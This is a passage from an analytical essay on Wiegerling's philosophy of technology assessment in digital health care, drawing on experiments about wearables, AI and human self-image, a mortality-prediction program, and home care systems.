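Wiegerling offers no studies of people who track themselves, but other researchers have done some. In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets on Affect, Behavior, and Health* (2023), Octavia Zahrt and colleagues gave 162 adults watches to wear for several weeks. Some of the watches showed about 40 percent fewer steps than the wearers had taken. The people with these watches ate less healthily, felt worse and had lower self-esteem, and their blood pressure and heart rate rose. In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy* (2018), Dimitri Gavriloff and colleagues gave 63 people with insomnia invented reports on their sleep the previous night. Those who received bad reports felt sleepier and less alert during the day.

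This is good evidence that a device can change how people feel, as the forecast about external bodies requires. It also counts against the idea that data don't reach people's experience of their health, because false data changed that experience in these cases. But people can believe a step count without believing that they are machines, and readings from bathroom scales have upset people for generations. A few weeks with a watch also can't show how growing up with one would affect someone.

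An ethnographic study gives the second forecast some support. In *From data fetishism to quantifying selves* (2017), Tamar Sharon and Dorien Zandbergen studied members of the Quantified Self, a movement of people who record their own lives and meet to compare results. They found that some members used tracking as an exercise in mindfulness, some to resist social norms and some to help them tell others about their lives, rather than simply worshipping the numbers. However, these members use their data to tell their stories, whereas Wiegerling expects people to tell stories against the data. They are also enthusiasts who chose to track themselves, so they are a poor guide to employees whose company hands out wristbands.

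### Experiments on AI and the picture of human beings

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin asked whether news about AI changes what people consider essential to being human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI, What Does It Mean to Be Human?* (Simmons, 2023) describes their research. They first asked 200 people to rate humans and AI on 20 traits. Humans were rated higher on all of them, but the gap was small for ten traits, such as logic, language and memory, and large for the other ten, such as humour, morality and love. About 800 people then read an article about either AI or trees and rated how essential each trait was to being human. Those who read about AI rated the traits that set humans apart as more essential. They did not rate logic or language as less essential, although the researchers had expected them to.

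Santoro and Monin call this the AI Effect. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), they report four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants. People who had just read about clever machines emphasized what machines lack, which goes against the machine forecast. The result is closer to the self as difference, except that here people contrast the whole species with machines rather than themselves with their data.

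The participants read their articles in the months before ChatGPT became widely known, when it still seemed that only humans could have a personality. Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who routinely use such systems still feel threatened by them. Ratings given minutes after reading an article can show which way people first react, but not whether they get used to what they read about.

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found an effect in the opposite direction. They propose that when a machine seems to have feelings, people see it as closer to human, and that because they still think it has less of a mind than a person, they come to see people in general as slightly more like machines. In one experiment, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance credited it with more of a mind. They were then more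 willing to give factory workers shakes instead of meals, house workers in tiny capsule rooms or track their every movement in a warehouse. Their support averaged 3.04 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.64 in the parkour group.

In another experiment, 280 people read either that AI could "feel" human emotions or that it could not. They then placed a random stranger on a scale from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a fully developed human being. The average was about 78 in the first group and 83 in the second. Everyone also read about harsh working conditions in Amazon's warehouses before choosing between an Amazon and a Costco gift card that they might win. In the first group 65 percent chose Amazon, and 52 percent of the second did.

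This is closer to what Wiegerling fears, but the effects are small and depend on how the researchers described the machine. Among 651 people, reading about a virtual therapist that responds to subtle emotions slightly lowered the humanity they saw in others. Reading about a program that makes difficult medical diagnoses had no detectable effect. With 451 other participants, Kim and McGill again showed the dancing or the parkour robot, but told some of them that it could also see infrared and X-rays. Among those who were told this, the dancing robot led people to see *more* humanity in others than the parkour robot did. If this holds outside the laboratory, a chatbot that sounds sympathetic would do more than a system with obviously superhuman abilities to make people see themselves as closer to machines.

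The two sets of results are compatible, because someone can think love is essential to being human and still see little of it in strangers. Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, while Kim and McGill mostly asked how human other people are. Neither team asked participants how they saw themselves, but Oliver Jacobs, Farid Pazhoohi and Alan Kingstone did in *Large Language Models Have Divergent Effects on Self-Perceptions of Mind*. After reading a language model's answers, their participants rated their own abilities to act and to feel more highly than before, but thought these abilities less uniquely human. Wiegerling does not separate how people see themselves from how they see human beings in general, yet the two can apparently change in opposite directions.

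Researchers would need a longer study to detect a slow cultural change. Preferably, they would start before people get the device and ask them every few years whether they trust the device or their own feelings when the two disagree. Pacemaker patients would be a good group to include because some have lived with a maintenance cycle for decades. Arne Larsson, who received the first implanted pacemaker in 1958, had more than twenty before he died in 2001. Researchers could compare how such patients describe themselves with how heart patients who only take tablets describe themselves.

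## What he wants technology assessment to ask

A change in how people see themselves may take decades, but hospitals won't wait that long to buy a computer system. Wiegerling wants critics to be involved while engineers are still developing such systems, and to look first at the people who will have to act. Before any ethical verdict on digital health care, Wiegerling and Heil ask whether the technology weakens the identity of the person who acts, whether it makes it harder for that person to tell what is real, and whether it reduces their choice.

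### Why these questions come first

Wiegerling and Heil call the questions metaethical because they concern whether ethical judgement is possible at all. People can be held responsible only for what they have chosen. So someone must have acted, been able to understand the situation and had an alternative.

Suppose a patient receives the wrong dose of a drug. If five nurses share one login, nobody can tell who ordered it. If the screen showed another patient's weight, the nurse did not know the dose was wrong. If the software accepted only one dose, she had no choice. In each case, it would be hard to blame anyone on the ward for breaking the hospital's rule about careful dosing, even if the rule is excellent.

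A "yes" to one of the questions doesn't necessarily make a technology objectionable. A pill box with a compartment for each day reduces choice, but few people would object to it. Wiegerling and Heil allow for degrees, from weakening the person who acts to abolishing them, but they don't say at what point the effect becomes unacceptable.

They also don't think the law can answer this for them. They can imagine situations in which a theatre nurse ought to overstep her role, even though hospital rules settle which tasks are hers and which are the surgeon's, and no law would cover her.

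### Dignity, autonomy and subsidiarity

They base the verdict itself on three values, which they find in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, mainly in its first two articles. Dignity is every person's right to count as a unique being and an end in themselves, never just as the holder of a role. Autonomy is the right to lead one's own life. Subsidiarity means that decisions stay with the people concerned and that help must not take over from them, even where that would suit society. It also means that those in power must share responsibility with as many people as possible.

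Wiegerling (2014), in *Entlastung vs. Entmündigung* (relief versus loss of say), explains how autonomy, dignity and subsidiarity are related. Autonomy is an ideal that nobody fully reaches in a complex society. Dignity means treating people as if they were autonomous, so it still protects patients who are too ill or confused to decide. Subsidiarity comes from Catholic social teaching, but Wiegerling thinks it follows, in a way, from the other two.

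### The patient with the 83 percent

Wiegerling and Heil mention the program that estimates a patient's probability of dying only in a list, without analyzing it. Applying their questions and values to it leads to different answers depending on what the hospital does with the estimate. One hospital might move every patient with an estimate above 80 percent from curative to palliative care. Another might use the same estimate only as a reason for a doctor to talk with the patient.

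Under the 80 percent rule it is unclear who acts. The doctor signs the form, a committee chose the threshold and a company trained the program, and each can point to the others. If the doctor has to give her own reasons for recommending the move, the patient can still question her.

The answer about reality depends less on how the program is used. If the program is well calibrated, about 83 of 100 patients with this estimate will die within the period, and nobody knows whether this patient is among the other 17. But doctors also find it hard to tell what is real here. In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients* (2000), Nicholas Christakis and Elizabeth Lamont had 343 doctors estimate how long 468 patients entering hospice care would live. The doctors overestimated survival by a factor of about five. A good program could therefore make the situation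 clearer.

The rule could spoil this advantage. If treatment would have saved some of the patients the hospital moves, more than 83 in 100 of them will die, perhaps 90. A program retrained on their records will put the next such patient's risk of death at 90 percent, and the forecast will look more accurate than before.

The rule also removes the patient's choice, whereas an early conversation can expand it. Christopher Manz and colleagues tested something like this with cancer doctors in a trial published in 2020. They sent the doctors lists of patients with a high predicted risk of dying within six months, along with reminders and comparisons with their colleagues. The doctors then recorded conversations about the patient's goals and wishes in 15.2 percent of encounters with high-risk patients, compared with 3.6 percent without the intervention. The reminders may explain much of the increase,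 and most of these patients still had no such conversation.

A program for timing the move to palliative care also leaves out the option of having both kinds of care at once. Jennifer Temel and colleagues, in *Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (2010), found that patients who received palliative care alongside their cancer treatment from early on lived for a median of 11.6 months, compared with 8.9 months for those who received standard treatment. Whoever commissions such a program has already narrowed the choice, however the ward uses the result.

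According to Wiegerling and Heil, dignity is in danger when a patient counts only as an example of a type. Any prognosis treats her as an example of a type, so the danger lies in considering nothing else about her. The rule behind the prognosis covers only the type, but the doctor can still consider her as an individual when they talk, unless the doctor merely reads the number off the screen.

They also write that autonomy suffers if systems make existential decisions for patients. But they think systems only deliver results that people accept as decisions, so their criticism should be directed at the hospital. Respecting a patient's autonomy doesn't require a hospital to offer treatment that can't work, but a patient with a 17 percent chance of surviving the period may want to take that chance.

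Under subsidiarity, who sets the threshold matters as much as who applies it. If administrators choose 80 percent because it balances the budget, they take over the patient's decision in society's interest, and doctors won't correct that by applying the rule conscientiously. Wiegerling and Heil expect hospitals to resist such outside demands.

Most of these answers come from studying the ward rather than the software, which makes it hard to assess the program early. Before a hospital installs it, an assessor can say what the estimate means and which uses would be wrong, but nobody can tell from the design whether doctors will still disagree with the program after two years of night shifts.

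### Relief and loss of say

In the 2014 article, Wiegerling applies the same values to assistance and care systems at home. He is less hostile to technology here than his other texts might suggest. He thinks an ageing society can't look after its members humanely without such systems, because it is too late to manage with staff alone. He adds that computer scientists would want intelligent environments even without this need, and that others hope to save money.

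Wiegerling takes the idea of relief from Arnold Gehlen, a German philosopher who in 1940 described human beings as deficient animals that make up for weak instincts and dull senses with tools, habits and culture. Wiegerling accepts that people need relief but asks what it is for, since people with no burdens would have nothing to decide.

One of his examples is an implant that measures a diabetic's blood sugar and releases insulin, which relieves the patient of checking and injecting. He is more suspicious of systems that monitor moods and respond by offering a mood-lifting drug or phoning a friend, because their designers claim to capture what a person "really" wants.

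Relief becomes *Entmündigung*, the loss of one's say, when others see someone only as a sick, disabled or old person, when they withhold options the person could grasp, or when the person can't leave the system even for a while. Wiegerling insists that this holds even when it is done for the person's supposed good. People may decide against their health for the sake of something else, even a short-lived pleasure, such as a diabetic eating birthday cake.

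He admits that leaving the system is delicate, since a brief interruption can be fatal and a passing mood may conflict with what someone wants in the long run. So he demands a temporary exit only where survival does not depend on the support. He also demands that users be able to see what the system is doing and switch functions off easily. This is his most practical proposal, and an engineer could build it, but designers would have to give up part of their plan to make the interface disappear.

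Wiegerling sets aside severe dementia, where he thinks the question of autonomy no longer arises. But dementia usually develops over years, and a woman who can no longer manage her bank account may still know that she doesn't want a sensor in her bedroom.

Krings begins her reply by noting that Wiegerling repeatedly lists the old, the disabled and the sick together, as if they formed a group apart from normal people. She cites the philosopher Michael Sandel's example of a deaf couple in the United States who considered deafness a cultural identity, not a deficiency that needed relief, and chose a sperm donor with five generations of deafness in his family. Krings concludes that people begin to lose their say long before anyone installs a device, and that researchers can contribute to this by the way they classify people. The criticism is effective because Wiegerling himself objects to seeing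 people only in such roles.

Wiegerling also questions the need for the technology. Forecasts of a care shortage use reliable population figures but usually leave out the political mistakes that helped cause the lack of qualified nurses. Machines will seem more necessary to a government that accepts the shortage as inevitable than to one that trains and keeps more staff.

Krings's main point is about autonomy, which she says debates on care technology treat as the ability to manage alone at home, and then as a matter of the right equipment. Yet carers often have to find out what somebody wants through many rounds of interaction. A man who pushes the spoon away may be full or in pain, or he may hate being fed. A nurse who knows him can try things and watch his face. Following nursing scholars, Krings calls care something people do with the lived body. Wiegerling had co-written a book on the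 lived body, so it is odd that he doesn't use the idea in this article and that she has to bring it up.

Krings doesn't oppose technology, but she offers no test for a particular device or carer, so a reader who wants to know whether a given bed sensor goes too far gets little help from her. Close contact doesn't guarantee respect either. A nurse may understand that a patient could feed himself and still feed him because it saves ten minutes. Wiegerling's ban on taking over what people can do for themselves applies to nurses as much as to robots.

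### Human beings as a blind spot

Twelve years later, the same journal published *Technikfolgenabschätzung trifft Anthropologie* (technology assessment meets anthropology) by Grunwald (2026), the head of their institute. Grunwald calls the human being a blind spot of technology assessment. Assessors deal with people as consumers, experts, citizens or those affected, and take for granted what a human being is. Grunwald argues that they do have a picture of the human being, but that it mostly stays implicit. In this picture, people are free, can take matters into their own hands and settle them by discussion.

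The subject has come up anyway over the past two decades, in debates about using technology to improve human beings, gene editing and AI. Grunwald gives the example of people who turn from subjects into objects of digital decisions, such as passengers in self-driving cars. He wants assessors to examine effects on self-understanding alongside ecological, social, political and economic ones. He adds that they have made first attempts to address pictures of the human being but still have no systematic approach.

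This is close to what Wiegerling had been asking for, but Grunwald does not cite him. The two colleagues may have exchanged ideas without citing them. Still, the omission suggests that Wiegerling's questions have not become ones the field routinely asks. Remmers, from the University of Osnabrück, has also used philosophical premises about human beings to set limits on technology in care.

Wiegerling and Grunwald were both on the team of FUTUREBODY, a project on neurotechnology and the future of the body that ran from 2018 to 2022, according to ITAS's *FUTUREBODY* page. Neurotechnology connects devices, such as cochlear implants for hearing, to the nervous system. The project's partners came from Calgary, Freiburg and Vienna.

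Its results are mostly concepts and discussions. The funder's summary, ERA-Net NEURON's *ELSA Project FUTUREBODY*, highlights "cyberbilities", which concern what people become able to do together with such technology. The team also showed science fiction films in three countries and discussed them with the audience. *Perception and reaction of undergraduate critical disability studies students* (Salvatore, Sami and colleagues, 2025) analyses how 89 students responded to six of the films. Studying responses to films can show what people think of implants, but not how an implant feels after ten years.

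The project's coordinator, Christopher Coenen, gives the clearest statement about the body. He told Gunkel and Stoff (2024), in *Geteilte Körperlichkeit und verteilte Körperlichkeit*, that participants at an event in Berlin broadly agreed that separating body and mind makes no sense. The participants included researchers, a tattooist and meditation teachers. Wiegerling would welcome their agreement, but it doesn't make the view true, and people who spend their working lives on the body are likely to hold it.

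Coenen's views on refusal add to Wiegerling's exit option, because being able to switch a device off is of little use if life without it has become impossible. Coenen argues that people must be able to refuse technology in their bodies and still live as equals. Someone born without legs, for example, shouldn't have to wear prostheses because nobody built a ramp.

An assessor who asks only whether patients can leave a system would miss cases where the company stops supporting it. *Neurotechnology through the lens of users and as a novel field*, a 2026 review by Ashouri, Weh and colleagues that several FUTUREBODY researchers co-wrote, describes one such case. Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants in 2019, and users had almost no help until 2023.

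### Whose picture of the human being

Wiegerling takes his idea of autonomy from Kant and his idea of subsidiarity from Catholic social teaching. A citizen who shares neither tradition may ask why advisers to a parliament should judge technology by these values. Grunwald warns that pictures of the human being arise at particular times and can express power or ideology, though Wiegerling at least states his own openly.

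His first answer would be Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. But its first two articles don't mention subsidiarity, and he and Heil insist that nobody can derive ethics from law. The constitution explains why a German adviser would start from dignity and autonomy, but it can't show that these principles are right to someone who rejects them.

Wiegerling and Heil think the debate has neglected cultural differences, although cultures differ over food, exercise, gender roles and even how people understand an illness. These differences matter more once doctors start monitoring how people live. Wiegerling's concept of autonomy allows for most of them, since it includes the right to live unhealthily.

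It doesn't leave room for all of them. Some families would rather hear the 83 percent figure themselves and keep it from the patient. She can exercise her autonomy by letting her son handle everything, but somebody has to ask her first. If the family objects even to that, Wiegerling's values favour the patient, but his texts contain no argument that would persuade the family.

He wouldn't let a majority settle it either. He and Heil write that under certain conditions people can reach a consensus on anything. An ethical norm needs more than recognition. It should also connect with an inherited ethos, and the experience of institutions and the limits of where the norm applies matter too. They refer to the provisional morality of Descartes, who in 1637 resolved to keep to the laws and customs of his country while he doubted everything else. This makes their view of norms less fixed than the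 objection assumes, though it is hard to reconcile with Wiegerling's statement in 2014 that dignity is not negotiable. A plural society also complicates the appeal to an inherited ethos, because people there inherit more than one.

Some of his demands don't depend on his picture of human beings. A Catholic, a utilitarian and someone who thinks every human choice has a physical cause can all want an off switch. But his case against systems that read people's moods depends on Kant's idea of freedom. Someone who believes only in physical causes may still object to a flat that offers her pills whenever she looks sad, but she has no reason to accept his argument.
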